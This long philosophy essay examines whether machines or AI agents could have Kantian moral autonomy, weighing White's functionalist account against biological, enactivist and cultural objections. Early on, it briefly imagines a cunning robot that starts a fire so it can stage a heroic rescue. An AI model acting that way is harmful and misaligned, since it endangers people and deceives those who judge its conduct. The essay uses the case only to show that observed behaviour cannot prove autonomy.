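White thinks of conscience as a kind of comparison in which the agent steps back from its immediate situation, imagines what an action would bring about, and measures the result against the ideal community. In his example, a robot is cleaning a house when a fire traps the neighbour's cat. If the robot stops sweeping and rescues the cat out of concern for it, it shows autonomy. White admits that watching the rescue would not prove that the robot was autonomous, because a cunning robot might start the fire to look like a hero. He therefore wants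 to look inside the robot, and supposes that we could measure the tension in an artificial conscience as we measure the tension in a spring. A light on the robot might turn from blue to red as it considered worse actions, and a robot that was working to make the world better might earn permission to cover the light.

In the fourth step, White argues against Tom Ziemke, who denies that robots have the material constitution for full autonomy. Ziemke distinguishes the autonomy that observers ascribe to a robot from true autonomy, which he thinks emerges only when a system produces itself, as a living cell does. White asks what would follow if a robot did organise itself in the relevant way. If Ziemke would then call it autonomous, robots lack a kind of organisation, and their materials matter only if they prevent it. Ziemke also calls true autonomy "noumenal", Kant's word for things as they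 are in themselves. White points out that when Kant's agent thinks of itself as noumenal, it thinks of itself as pure intelligence, independent of time. It is therefore odd to make noumenal autonomy depend on chemistry.

White's reply works against the claim that metal and silicon by themselves disqualify a robot from autonomy. It does not answer the claim that autonomy requires real self-production, whatever the material. White partly agrees with this second claim, since he writes that life seems to contribute something essential to Kantian agency, but he then argues for an agent that is not alive. He can hold both views only if the essential contribution is having needs, and if life is just one way of having them.

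### Molecules and vacuum cleaners

White argues that needs do not require a living body by tracing them to chemistry. An isolated molecule at absolute zero would settle into the arrangement with the least internal strain. Heat and collisions keep knocking real molecules out of that arrangement, but the molecules tend to return to it. White calls chlorine "hungry" for electrons and suggests that all systems, including artificial ones, seek equilibrium with their surroundings. He thinks people do something similar, though far more elaborate, when they move from strained states such as hunger or a bad conscience to unstrained ones.

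If seeking equilibrium is the condition for having needs, almost anything can meet it. A cooling cup of tea does, because it is approaching equilibrium with the kitchen. The condition then rules out as little as Putnam's claim that everything is an automaton. It also misdescribes living things. A bacterium stays alive by keeping itself out of equilibrium with its surroundings, as White acknowledges, and approaches equilibrium when it dies.

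White's other conditions rule out molecules and tea. An agent must actively maintain itself against disturbance. It must also be able to act on internal considerations without reacting to every stimulus, and to represent alternatives to itself, including principles. But then these abilities distinguish agents from other things, and the comparison with chlorine adds nothing to the argument.

A robot vacuum cleaner is a more awkward case because it has something like a need and something like a task, and the two conflict. When its battery runs low, it stops cleaning, returns to its dock, and later comes back to finish the floor. Benossi and Bernecker describe a similar conflict in a self-driving car, between protecting human life and keeping its passengers comfortable. Neither machine is a moral agent. The vacuum cleaner does not adopt "finish the floor" as a law for itself, let alone for a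 community it belongs to. Conflict between a need and a task is therefore not enough for autonomy.

An agent apparently needs inclinations to have duties, but not to govern itself. If so, White could drop his second step, and the lack of a living body would matter even less. Kant thought that God has a "holy will", which always wills what is right and has no contrary desires. "Ought" does not apply to such a will, because it has nothing to overcome. Yet Schönecker (2022), in *Kant's Argument from Moral Feelings*, quotes Kant as saying that its maxims necessarily agree with the laws of autonomy. But being unable to disobey its rules does not give a computer a holy will. As Schönecker says, a holy being wills the good, and he denies that a computer wills anything.

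White also promises a perfectly reliable machine, although he accepts Tonkens's point that a Kantian agent must be able to act immorally. He reasons that an agent in harmony with the kingdom of ends would be very reluctant to leave it. This reasoning has some merit, since a woman may be certain never to betray a friend even though she has every opportunity. But a firm character does not guarantee good conduct, and White himself says that the reliability of moral machines will depend on how thoroughly we corrupt them.

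Benossi and Bernecker discuss an example of Harry Frankfurt's that suggests a better way out of Tonkens's dilemma. Black wants Jones to kill Smith, and has a device that will make Jones do it if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons, so the device does nothing. Many philosophers hold Jones responsible although he could not have avoided killing Smith. Similarly, a machine could act on its own principles but have an override that would stop it just before it did serious harm. If the override never operates, the machine refrained from serious harm for its own reasons, even though it could not have done such harm. Kant would not accept that an agent can be responsible without freedom, but he would have less reason to object to this override, because it would block the act without interfering with the machine's choice.

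Engineers might have reason to want such a machine, contrary to what Tonkens assumes. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that systems that are capable agents but lack moral autonomy are more dangerous than those that have it, because they are less likely to arrive at moral behaviour on their own.

### Must the agent feel the conflict?

A spring can be under tension without feeling anything. White says that what the tension in an artificial conscience feels like "is not a question", because autonomy depends only on the capacity to be in that condition. But elsewhere he relies heavily on feeling. He writes of moral pleasure and self-abhorrence, and adopts the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's idea that feelings reflect how easily or badly life is going.

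Schönecker thinks that feeling is indispensable. On his reading of Kant, reason tells people what the moral law requires, but they recognise that it binds them through a feeling, which Kant calls respect. His argument is:

1. A being with inclinations can recognise that the moral law binds it only through the feeling of respect.
2. A feeling exists only if someone feels it.
3. Computers feel nothing.
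4. So a computer cannot recognise that the moral law binds it, and has no practical reason.

Knowing what a law requires is different from recognising that it binds you. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) presents a logic that applies the universal-law test to actions together with their purposes, and derives moral norms by formal proof. Schönecker allows that a machine could run such a test, but denies that it would understand the result as a command. Similarly, a tourist can work out from a country's tax code what a resident must pay without thinking that she owes anything herself.

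Schönecker uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary to show that feelings are more than functions. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like, so there was more to know than the physical facts. If acting on a principle requires the feeling of respect, Block's doubts about felt qualities become a serious objection to machine autonomy.

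But respect also has a function, which is to lead an agent to put the law before its own wishes. A machine might have a state that served the same function. The state would arise when the machine judged that a principle applied to it, would outweigh the machine's other aims, and would make it treat its lapses as failures it should correct. Kant's text supports Schönecker's view that human beings feel respect, but it is less clear that a very different rational being would have to. Benossi and Bernecker require only that a robot whose aims can conflict with reason have some way for the moral law to bind it. They also doubt that emotion is a good general test of moral agency, since psychopaths may be responsible for what they do, and babies have normal emotions but are not responsible.

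Schönecker is less certain that computers feel nothing than his argument suggests. He concedes that if minds evolved out of matter, a mind could also arise in a computer. He considers this very unlikely because even a single cell is extremely complex, whereas a computer is so primitive that we have no more reason to credit it with a mind than we have to credit a sewing machine with one. This judgement is about existing computers, and better ones could overturn it. He also argues, moving from feeling to freedom, that even a computer with feelings could not feel respect, because respect comes from reason and reason is not part of nature.

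### Can anyone build a free will?

Kant himself wrote about an artificial human being. Fedotova (2023), in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent*, cites a passage in which Kant supposes that God is the ultimate cause of everything people do. A person would then be a puppet, or an automaton like those of Jacques de Vaucanson, the eighteenth-century inventor who built a mechanical flute player. Even if the automaton could think, its spontaneity would be an illusion, because someone else would be the ultimate cause of its movements, even though their immediate causes were inside it.

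Fedotova extends this to artificial intelligence, arguing that a machine's aims are those of the people who made it, and that anything it does that they did not intend is a fault for them to correct, not an act of will. Benossi and Bernecker say that it makes no difference whether a robot's principles are hard-wired or learned. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, liken AI systems to Kant's prudent merchant, who charges fair prices only because it is good for business, and add that an AI system cannot do otherwise. Randomness would not give a machine free will because, as Schönecker explains, a free will determines itself by a law, and chance is lawless.

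No improvement in hardware or software could answer this objection, because engineers can only arrange natural causes, and freedom in Kant's sense includes independence from such causes.

But the same reasoning would rule out human freedom. Kant held that natural laws determine everything people do in the world we observe. He made room for freedom by distinguishing the person as she appears in that world from the person as she is in herself, and nobody could discover the difference by examining her brain. If natural causation in the brain is compatible with freedom, natural causation in a computer could be too.

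Having a maker does not rule out freedom either. Fedotova reports Kant's view that God creates human beings without causing their actions. Parents also make children by a physical process, and Kant admits in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that we cannot conceive how such a process produces a free being. White can therefore agree that nobody can engineer freedom of the will. He writes that moral agents are neither created nor born, but become moral through education and action. An engineer, like a parent, would provide the conditions for a moral agent to develop but could not make it moral.

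A Kantian might answer that people have special evidence of their own freedom. Each of us is aware that the moral law binds us, and Kant thought that this awareness is how we learn that we are free. But we have no such awareness of anyone else's freedom, whether a machine's or a neighbour's. We regard our neighbours as free because they resemble us, and the dispute is about which resemblances matter. Kant's theory may leave us unable to prove that any machine is free, but this does not prove that no machine could be.

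On the remaining worry, about borrowed principles, Benossi and Bernecker rely on an interpretation by Pauline Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek, on which autonomous people do not invent the content of the moral law but make it binding on themselves. On this view, people can be autonomous even though most of them learned their principles from someone else, and a machine is not ruled out just because its principles came from a programmer. Benossi and Bernecker say that robots still seem unable to make the law binding on themselves, but they give little independent argument for this.

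### Kant without functionalism

The preprint supports Lassiter's diagnosis that White is a functionalist. White defines conscience by what it does. He says that the difference between a detached knower and a moral agent is functional as well as felt, and he takes up Versenyi's proposal that a safe robot would be "morally isomorphic" to a human being, with the same structure in a different body. His fourth step applies the claim of multiple realisability to conscience. This does not make him a computationalist, because his agent must have needs and live in the world that its actions create. An anti-functionalist could accept everything he says about how conscience works in people but deny that the same organisation would give a machine a conscience.

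A Kantian can reach part of White's conclusion without functionalism. Kant says that autonomy is the ground of the dignity of every rational nature, human or not, and he counted God and angels among rational beings. So if a machine is a rational being with a will, its body is no reason to deny it autonomy or dignity. Versenyi makes this point, which does not depend on any theory of what mental states are. Even someone who believed that reason belongs to an immaterial soul could accept it. But White also claims that a machine with a certain organisation *would* be a rational being with a will, and for that he needs a principle that lets him infer reason from organisation.

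*Artificial Persons* (2026) takes a less ambitious principle from John Rawls, the political philosopher who adapted Kant's idea of the person. Rawls held that persons have two moral powers, a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. *Artificial Persons* argues that if an AI system can exercise these powers, it is autonomous even if it feels nothing. It would need only ends that it could articulate, defend and revise on reasonable grounds. A Kantian who accepts this argument need not say that pain, or the look of red, is a functional state. She still has to explain the difference between a machine that revises its ends for a reason and one that only produces sentences about doing so, and the obvious way is by what the reason causes the machine to do.

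## The biological objection: only what keeps itself alive has aims

White's reply to Ziemke left one claim unrefuted, that an autonomous being has to produce and maintain itself. Most of its defenders argue that a machine goes on existing whatever it does, so nothing is good or bad for the machine itself, and it has no aims of its own to govern. They don't object to metal or silicon as such. Many of them are enactivists, who belong to the 4E family and hold that minds arise from the activity by which living things keep themselves alive.

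### How a cell makes itself

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the theory of autopoiesis in the early 1970s, with the single cell as their model. In a bacterium that lives on sugar, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. Proteins in the membrane let sugar into the cell.
2. Enzymes, which are proteins that speed up particular reactions, break the sugar down. This releases energy and yields small molecules.
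3. Other enzymes use the energy and the small molecules to make new proteins, including more enzymes, and lipids, the fatty molecules of the membrane.
4. The new lipids and some of the new proteins join the membrane.
5. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their products close enough together to go on reacting, and lets in more sugar.

The fifth step leads back to the first. Enzymes and lipids wear out, so the cell has to keep repeating the cycle. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars, while other firms make its robots and walls.

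Shirt-Ediss criticises much research on the origin of life for treating the first cells as chemicals in a bag. The membrane and the chemistry inside it have to work together from an early stage, partly because water flows through a membrane towards the side with more dissolved molecules and can burst it. Modern cells control their volume, but the earliest cell-like compartments could not.

A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. But it makes neither the wax nor the wick, and it has no membrane. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) consider it controversial whether such systems, which keep their form only while energy flows through them, determine themselves at all.

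### Having something at stake

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1968 that an organism's way of existing gives it a goal. A stone lasts without doing anything. An organism lasts only as long as it keeps replacing its own matter, so Jonas called existence the "intrinsic goal" of metabolism. His argument has four steps:

1. An organism continues to exist only if it does certain things, such as taking in food.
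2. It can fail to do them, and then it ceases to exist.
3. So some conditions are good for the organism itself and others are bad for it, whatever anyone else wants.
4. So the organism has an aim of its own, which is to go on existing.

The last step is the weakest, because a thing can depend on something without aiming at it. A flame needs oxygen and goes out in a draught, but few people would say that it aims to go on burning.

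Jonas also argued that an artefact gets its identity from people. The parts of a clock make up one thing because somebody uses them together to tell the time. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde develop this into a regress argument. If a thing were an individual only when an observer treated it as one, the observer would also have to be an individual, which would require a second observer, and so on without end. Some individuals must therefore mark themselves off from their surroundings without an observer. This is a good argument that some individuality does not depend on observers, but it does not show that only living things have that kind of individuality.

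In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo strengthened the case that organisms have aims by adding a condition he called adaptivity. Autopoiesis is all or nothing. A starving bacterium produces itself just as a well-fed one does, until it stops, so autopoiesis alone cannot explain why starving is *worse*. An adaptive system can register that it is nearing the limit of its survival and turn back before it gets there. Many bacteria swim in a fairly straight line, tumble, and set off in a random new direction, but they tumble less often when the concentration of food is rising. Such a bacterium leaves a place where sugar is running out while it can still swim, whereas a flame does not move towards fresh wax.

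Enactivists call this "sense-making". Sugar, for example, is food only for an organism that lives on it. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) warn that the common label "autopoietic enactivism" can mislead, because the theory's main developments extend the original account of autopoiesis or even depart from it.

Even a simple machine can be adaptive. A thermostat that turns on the heating at five degrees acts well before the pipes freeze, but it protects the pipes rather than itself. The flame sustains itself but does not act ahead of danger. The biological case depends on a single system that does both, acting early to protect the process that sustains it.

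### Three conditions on agency

Barandiaran and colleagues start from the ordinary idea that an agent does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms. They derive three conditions:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
- Normativity: the system regulates what happens according to norms that come from its own organisation, and it can fail to meet them.

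They hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient. Their examples show how a system can meet one or two of the conditions and still not be acting:

| | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gas in a container** | No | No | No |
| **Cell into which sugar seeps** | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits |
| **Person with a Parkinson's tremor** | Yes | Yes | No |
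| **Kitten whose mother warms it** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Bacterium swimming towards food** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asymmetry is the hardest condition to define. An agent might be whichever party supplies the energy, but a bird that glides towards a target lets the wind do most of the work. It might be whichever party has more statistical influence on what happens next, but a woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who slips off it fall in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that an agent sometimes changes the *conditions* under which it and its surroundings affect each other. Let *S* be the state of the agent, *E* the state of its environment, *Q* all the conditions on their interaction, and *p* the conditions within *Q* that the agent can change. Then:

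- d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)
- d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)
- Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), for a limited time

In the first two lines, the agent and the environment each affect how the other changes. The third line breaks this symmetry because the agent's own state alters *p* for a while. The diver's muscles take her from standing on rock to free fall, and after that gravity determines nearly all of her motion. The woman who slipped also ends up in free fall, but not through the action of her muscles.

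Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a scientist can often choose whether to treat something as a condition like *p* or as part of the state. This is awkward for them because they wanted a definition of agency that does not depend on an observer.

### A vacuum cleaner and a language model

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery is low looks a little like the bacterium. It steers itself, so it has at least some claim to asymmetry. But Barandiaran and colleagues think people usually call a robot an agent only because its parts are fixed together and the whole does something its designer finds useful. Neither of these gives the robot individuality in their sense. It also fails on normativity if the manufacturer decided that 15 per cent is a low battery. If the manufacturer had chosen 5 per cent, returning at 15 would have been a fault.

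If the vacuum cleaner runs flat under a sofa, its owner can charge it a year later and it will work as before, whereas a bacterium that runs out of energy soon starts to fall apart. Some bacteria are exceptions because they form spores that survive for years with almost no metabolism, but a spore that revives starts making itself again, which the vacuum cleaner never did.

Ziemke's distinction between the autonomy a system has and the autonomy that observers ascribe to it applies here. With Tom Froese, he contrasted the *behavioural* autonomy of a self-controlled machine with the *constitutive* autonomy of a living thing. *Conscious Enactive Computation* (Estrada, 2018) illustrates the behavioural kind with a dishwasher on a timer. Ziemke can accept that the robot's behaviour is real, and that it would return to its dock even in an empty house, while holding that the idea that returning is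 a success comes from the observer.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to large language models. They accept that computational functionalists can call these systems agents, since the systems draw sensible inferences from what amounts to a model of the world. But they think the systems do not meet the enactive definition.

Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say which individual the agent is supposed to be. It could be the trained network, the text passing through it, or the computer underneath, which works the same way whatever program it runs. The network does not produce itself, and once training is over, the text it processes does not change it. Its norms also come from outside, because engineers choose the measure of error that training reduces. They call its output "purpose-structured" because people wrote the training texts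 for their own purposes, and a model trained on those texts writes in similar ways.

The models do better on asymmetry. A bare model only responds to a prompt. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding features such as memory, planning, checks on its own output, tools, and other models to work with, so that what it writes now helps determine what it reads later. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

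One piece of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that a language model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but Saul changed its price without being told that the old one was not working. Still, the prompt had made growth the standard of success. Saul also did nothing about the browser that was using up its computer's memory. A more capable agent might have closed the browser in time and so protected a condition of its own operation, much as Di Paolo requires. But it would not have made any of the hardware or software it was protecting.

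### Moreno and Mossio's closed networks

In their 2015 book *Biological Autonomy*, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio try to specify how an organism is circular. Winning and Bechtel (2016), in *Review of Biological Autonomy*, explain that the book relies on a distinction between processes and constraints. A process is a flow of matter or energy, such as the breakdown of sugar. A constraint channels a process without being subject to it, as a pipe directs water or an enzyme directs a reaction.

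An organism takes in food and gives off waste and heat, so its processes are open to the world, but its constraints form a closed network. Each constraint exists because others channelled the processes that built it, and each helps to build or maintain others. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane maintain each other in this way. The pipes in a house are also constraints, but the water running through them does not help to make any of the plumbing.

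Moreno and Mossio hold that a system needs more than closure to be autonomous. It must also act on its environment in ways that help maintain the system, and it must be able to regulate its own constraints. For example, a bacterium can start making different enzymes when its food changes.

In Moreno and Mossio's theory, a part of an organism has a function if it helps to maintain the network that maintains it. Most rival accounts of function appeal either to what a part is disposed to do or to how it evolved. This theory does not depend on a part's history, so the parts of a cell that formed by chance this morning would already have functions. Having a human maker would therefore not disqualify a machine. If engineers built one with a closed network of constraints, its parts would have functions for the machine itself, whatever the engineers had wanted them for.

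Winning and Bechtel find this account of organisms compelling but see a problem, though not a fatal one, in how it defines a constraint. Moreno and Mossio say that a constraint stays the same while the process it channels runs. But organisms make or repair some constraints as fast as the processes those constraints channel. Winning and Bechtel prefer the biophysicist Howard Pattee's view that constraints appear only in a description that leaves out some physical detail. If Pattee is right, whether a system is closed depends partly on how much detail its description leaves out, and a functionalist may reasonably ask for the same freedom in describing a machine.

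### From survival to principles

A bacterium keeps itself alive but has no principles, so the biological objection still needs a connection between biological and moral autonomy, which Wheeler found missing. Enactivists usually make this connection by arguing that self-maintenance recurs at higher levels. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from protocells (simple cell-like compartments) to human autonomy.

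Habits form one of the levels in between. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that lasts because she keeps acting on them. A habit fades if she never exercises it, and one habit supports another. A philosopher may struggle to get a sentence right even though she will not die if she fails. She struggles because she sees herself as a philosopher and wants to do the work well, and by struggling she goes on being one.

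Without this extension, the theory would be wrong about some of the clearest cases of moral autonomy. A woman on hunger strike may be governing herself by a principle more completely than she ever has, even though the strike may kill her. Eubelen (2019) argues from four real-life cases that autonomy differs from both self-maintenance in behaviour and organisational closure, and can sometimes violate them. An enactivist can answer that the hunger striker is maintaining herself as the person she is, while harming herself as an organism.

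That answer is plausible, but it weakens the case against machines. If she is maintaining a network of commitments, then her metabolism does not explain why her principle binds her. Barandiaran and colleagues likewise say that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and that the interdependent processes in their definition could be patterns of brain activity or social habits instead of chemical reactions. Their definition therefore does not support the claim that only living things can be agents. Mossio and Bich are more restrictive, but even they say only that closure outside biology is highly unlikely.

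Moreno and Mossio similarly concede that an animal can think because its nervous system is partly independent of the constraints that keep it alive. Neurons can respond to a faint sound without the body first changing its digestion. The independence is never complete, because the brain needs food and oxygen. But this dependence shows only that a living body supports thinking in animals, not that it is part of what thinking is.

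For a software agent to maintain itself at the level of habits, Barandiaran and colleagues would require that each of its processes would run down without the others. Habits and enzymes meet this requirement, but files do not. Saul's successors keep, consult and revise notes, and one note may lead to another, but engineers design storage to preserve files whether or not anyone reads them. A programmer could imitate the fading of a habit by making unused notes delete themselves, but this would be a rule that the programmer had added and could remove.

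The neuroscientist Anil Seth's recent "biological naturalism" also connects life with mind, but it is mainly a view about consciousness and concerns agency only indirectly. Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and rejects the assumption that the right computation is enough for it. On his account, the brain constantly predicts and regulates the state of the body, and emotions and moods are part of how it does so. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present course of development, but becomes more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things.

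The implications of Seth's view for autonomy depend on whether an autonomous agent has to feel anything. Schönecker thinks it must at least feel respect for the moral law, and anyone who agrees with him can use Seth's view to argue that existing machines are not autonomous. *Artificial Persons* argues that revising one's ends for good reasons is enough. If so, a machine might be autonomous even if everything Seth says is true.

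### Can a computer meet the enactivists' definition?

Enactivists often contrast an open computer, which takes in symbols and puts out others, with a closed organism, whose activity keeps feeding back into its own organisation. Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst argue that this contrast is mistaken. Estrada sets out their reasoning, which starts from Maturana's own idea of self-determination:

1. A system determines itself if its organisation forms closed loops of feedback.
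2. A thermostat and a house form such a loop, because the thermostat changes the temperature of the house, and the temperature changes the state of the thermostat.
3. In a Turing machine, a head reads and writes symbols on a tape. What it writes now can affect what it reads later, so the head and the tape form a loop as well.
4. So a Turing machine determines itself.

Villalobos and Dewhurst treat the tape as part of the system, rather than as input and output outside the machine proper, as is usual. This is consistent with Maturana's idea, but their success suggests that the idea was too weak. As Estrada says, a thermostat and a house do not build each other. Without the thermostat, the house gets cold but stays standing. Later enactivists require more, and Estrada takes Mossio and his co-authors to require closure on at least two levels of organisation.

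Estrada tries to repair the argument by finding a second level in the program that controls the head. Like Block's vending machine, a program moves between a limited number of states, and very often returns to an earlier one. Estrada calls this a closed path and argues that it is a more basic kind of closure than the one enactivists rely on.

The repair fails because closed paths are too common. Estrada's own example is water that freezes and then thaws, and nobody thinks the water has determined itself. The vending machine also follows a closed path whenever a customer buys a Coke with two nickels. Estrada seems to see the difficulty and suggests that the depth of closure may matter less than which states it makes available to the system. That suggestion gives a reason to abandon closure as the test of autonomy, but it doesn't show that computers pass the test.

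Estrada is more persuasive in arguing that enactivism does not need its opposition to computation. Organisational closure is an abstract pattern, as is a table of states. Mossio and his co-authors have expressed a closed organisation in the lambda calculus, a formal language for describing computation, and they see no obstacle in principle to simulating one. An organism could therefore also be a computer.

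But simulating closure is different from having it. If a simulated cell dies, the chips that ran it still work as before. An enactivist can give up the claim that computing rules out agency and still hold that computing is not enough for agency.

### Machines with needs

Engineers have tried to give machines something to lose, or at least a functional equivalent. Their attempts differ in how much has been built and in whether failure would matter to the machine.

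Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, doubt that organisms and software differ deeply. They argue that a bacterium follows rules too, since its state and the forces acting on it determine what it does next, just as a program's state and instructions do. If creatures with concerns evolved from rule-following organisms, they reason, software could also come to have concerns. This is a good reply to the view that following rules excludes having aims. It is less effective against Jonas, whose claim was about what happens to organisms that fail to do what they need to do. He did not deny that they obey natural laws.

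Botelho and colleagues also built and demonstrated a program that starts with no information about its goals, abilities or surroundings. It observes its own actions, such as moving an object from one place to another, and works out what has to be true before each action and what changes afterwards. It then infers a goal that would make sense of its behaviour, and explains each action by what it contributed to that goal. They call the resulting meanings "cold", because the program has information about what matters to its goals but feels nothing. The goal may be only a useful way for the program to describe itself, though they also demonstrate a version that then changes its behaviour to fit the goal. The program's existence does not depend on reaching the goal in either version.

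In the late 1940s, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had built a machine with something closer to needs. His "homeostat" consisted of four connected electrical units, each with a pivoted magnet. When a magnet swung too far from its central position, a switch kept changing the unit's connections at random until the magnets settled. The machine could find a new stable arrangement even after Ashby interfered with its wiring. But Ashby had decided how far was too far, and a magnet that swung past that limit did the homeostat no harm.

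Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews more recent work, including robots that monitor their energy and adapt their actions to the power available. The review also proposes a general design based on interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. Such a machine would have to monitor internal variables, such as battery charge, heat and its own uncertainty, and keep them within bounds. Its uncertainty would have to influence how it learns and explores. It would also have to change its subgoals when its internal state drifted, without relying wholly on a reward someone else defined.

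The simplest version changes the reward from which the machine learns:

reward = task reward − λ × (penalty for leaving the safe range)

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the internal state counts compared with the task. Suppose a cleaning robot should keep its battery above 20 per cent, the penalty is one point for each percentage point below that, and λ is 2. Cleaning one more room would take the battery down to 15 per cent, for a weighted penalty of 10 points. If a clean room earns 8 points, the robot does better to return to its dock, but if it earns 12, the robot does better to carry on. Candia-Rivera hopes that success at the task could never make up for a serious internal failure. Subtracting a penalty achieves this only if the penalty can exceed any reward from the task.

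The internal state also affects how consistently the machine chooses the action that looks best. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(*Q*/τ), where *Q* is the action's expected value and τ (tau) is a number called the temperature. If two actions have values of 2 and 1, the machine picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time when τ is 1, and about 88 per cent of the time when τ is 0.5. When the battery runs down, a designer could lower τ to make the robot cautious or raise it to make the robot try new things. Candia-Rivera cites biological precedents for both.

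The framework as a whole is a proposal, and Candia-Rivera does not claim that such machines would care about anything. Designers impose the machines' objectives, and the machines have no concern for their own existence.

The robot's stake in its battery is partly real and partly stipulated. A flat battery really does stop the robot, but the importance of avoiding this is a setting. If a designer changed λ to zero, the robot would clean until it stopped. Similarly, a mutation can leave a bacterium unable to swim towards food. But if the mutant starves, the whole organism breaks down, including whatever made it indifferent to the food, whereas the robot's controller survives a flat battery intact.

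An agent like Saul could have more to lose. Suppose it had to pay for its own computing out of its app's revenue, and the company would delete every copy of it when the money ran out. Its survival would then depend on what it did, as Jonas requires. An enactivist might object that the danger comes from the company's policy, which the company could change, but a pet dog's survival also depends on its owner's decisions, and its hunger is still real. A better objection is that Saul would be buying its continued existence without producing any part of itself. Anyone who accepts this holds that having something to lose is not enough, and needs to explain why making one's own parts should matter so much more than earning the money to buy them.

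The clearest case of an artificial system with something at stake would be a chemical one. Shirt-Ediss reviews computer simulations of autopoiesis and laboratory work with lipid compartments, and describes both as rudimentary. Nothing is at stake for a simulated compartment, for the same reason that nothing is at stake for a simulated cell. But a real compartment that made its own lipids would fall apart if it stopped making them, and this would be a failure without a designer having to define it as one. It might not be obvious whether to call it a machine or an organism.

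## The cultural objection: persons are formed by shared practices

A newborn baby has everything that the biological critics say a machine lacks. She makes her own cells, she will die if nobody feeds her, and she cries well before hunger becomes dangerous. But she has no principles, and nobody blames her for crying at night. Over years among other people, she learns to keep promises, tell reasons from excuses, and feel ashamed of things that did her body no harm. Cultural critics of machine autonomy think this learning forms a mind that can have principles, rather than just supplying principles to a mind that was already complete.

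The cultural and biological objections can therefore lead to different judgements about the same artificial system. Suppose one laboratory makes an artificial cell that keeps itself alive, and another makes a lifeless robot that grows up in a family, gets told off and learns to apologise. A biological critic would look for the beginnings of autonomy in the cell, and a cultural critic in the robot.

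### Culture as part of thinking

In *Acts of Meaning* (1990), the psychologist Jerome Bruner argued that culture not only supplies much of what people think about but also gives their actions meaning, while biology sets limits on what they do. Bruner had helped to found cognitive psychology in the 1950s, and he complained that his colleagues had since replaced the study of meaning with the study of information processing. In his account, children learn what actions mean largely through stories about why people did what they did, and they come to understand their own lives in the same way.

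The claim that persons are formed by shared practices might be a claim about constitution. A woman at an auction raises her hand, intending to bid. Someone who had always lived alone on an island could raise her hand, but she could not intend to bid, because nothing she did would count as bidding. The practice of holding auctions is part of what makes the intention possible. Promising also depends on a shared practice in this way, but thirst does not.

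The auction example isn't enough to support the cultural objection to machines, because it shows that auctions must exist for anyone to bid, but not that the bidder must have grown up with them. A visitor who first read about auctions yesterday can make a valid bid today.

A critic can reply that the visitor was already a person, formed by a lifetime of other practices. Philosophers call this process enculturation, in which people develop their capacities by growing up with shared practices, language and norms. *Betwixt and between* (Fabry 2018) describes it as a slow transformation in which people acquire "cognitive practices", bodily ways of using the resources around them to complete a mental task. These practices come with norms. A pupil who learns long division on paper, for instance, has to put each digit in the right column.

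Long division also shows how 4E cognition (embodied, embedded, enacted and extended) applies to culture. The pupil's thinking is embodied because it relies partly on her hand and eye, and enacted because she reaches the answer by writing out the steps. It is embedded because she depends on paper and on a notation that other people invented. It is also extended if the paper is part of her thinking and not just an aid to it. That claim is much stronger than the claim that she needs the paper, and it requires a separate argument.

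Before answering White, Lassiter wrote about this subject with Joseph Vukov in *How to Power Encultured Minds* (Vukov and Lassiter 2018). They start from cultural psychologists' description of mind and culture as continually shaping each other. They explain this with causal powers, which are real capacities to bring things about, such as the power of water to dissolve salt. Their main example is the effect of infectious disease on culture and thought. Where disease is common, wariness of strangers may protect people and become a custom. Children then grow up wary and keep the custom going as adults.

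This explains how culture could become part of a mind without anything mysterious happening, but it does not obviously help the case against machines. A power is something a thing can do, and things with different histories can often do the same things. Salt from a mine, for example, dissolves just as well as salt from the sea. To exclude machines, a critic would have to show that only a human upbringing can produce the relevant powers.

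Most psychologists suppose that people understand one another by "mindreading", or working out what others believe and want from what they do. In *Enculturating folk-psychologists*, Victoria McGeer argues that mindreading succeeds largely because of "mindshaping", in which people learn to regulate their own thoughts and actions by shared norms and so become easier to read. If a man says he will come at six, his friends expect him to act like someone who intends to, and they complain if he doesn't. McGeer adds that adults still need this support. If she is right, even an adult's self-government depends partly on being held to their word by other people, and an agent that nobody held to anything would find it hard to start governing itself.

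### Being right, and caring about it

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin make a bolder claim about what culture contributes. They are radical enactivists, and as Förster (2019), in *Enactivism and Robotic Language Acquisition*, notes, they deny that low-level cognition needs any content. A thought has content if it presents the world as being a certain way, so that it can be true or false. Their case is roughly this:

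1. In nature, some things vary reliably with others. The number of rings in a tree varies with its age.
2. Reliable variation is not content. A tree with a missing ring has not made a mistake about its age.
3. Evolution can make a frog snap at flies, but this gives the frog something to aim at. It does not give the frog a claim about flies.
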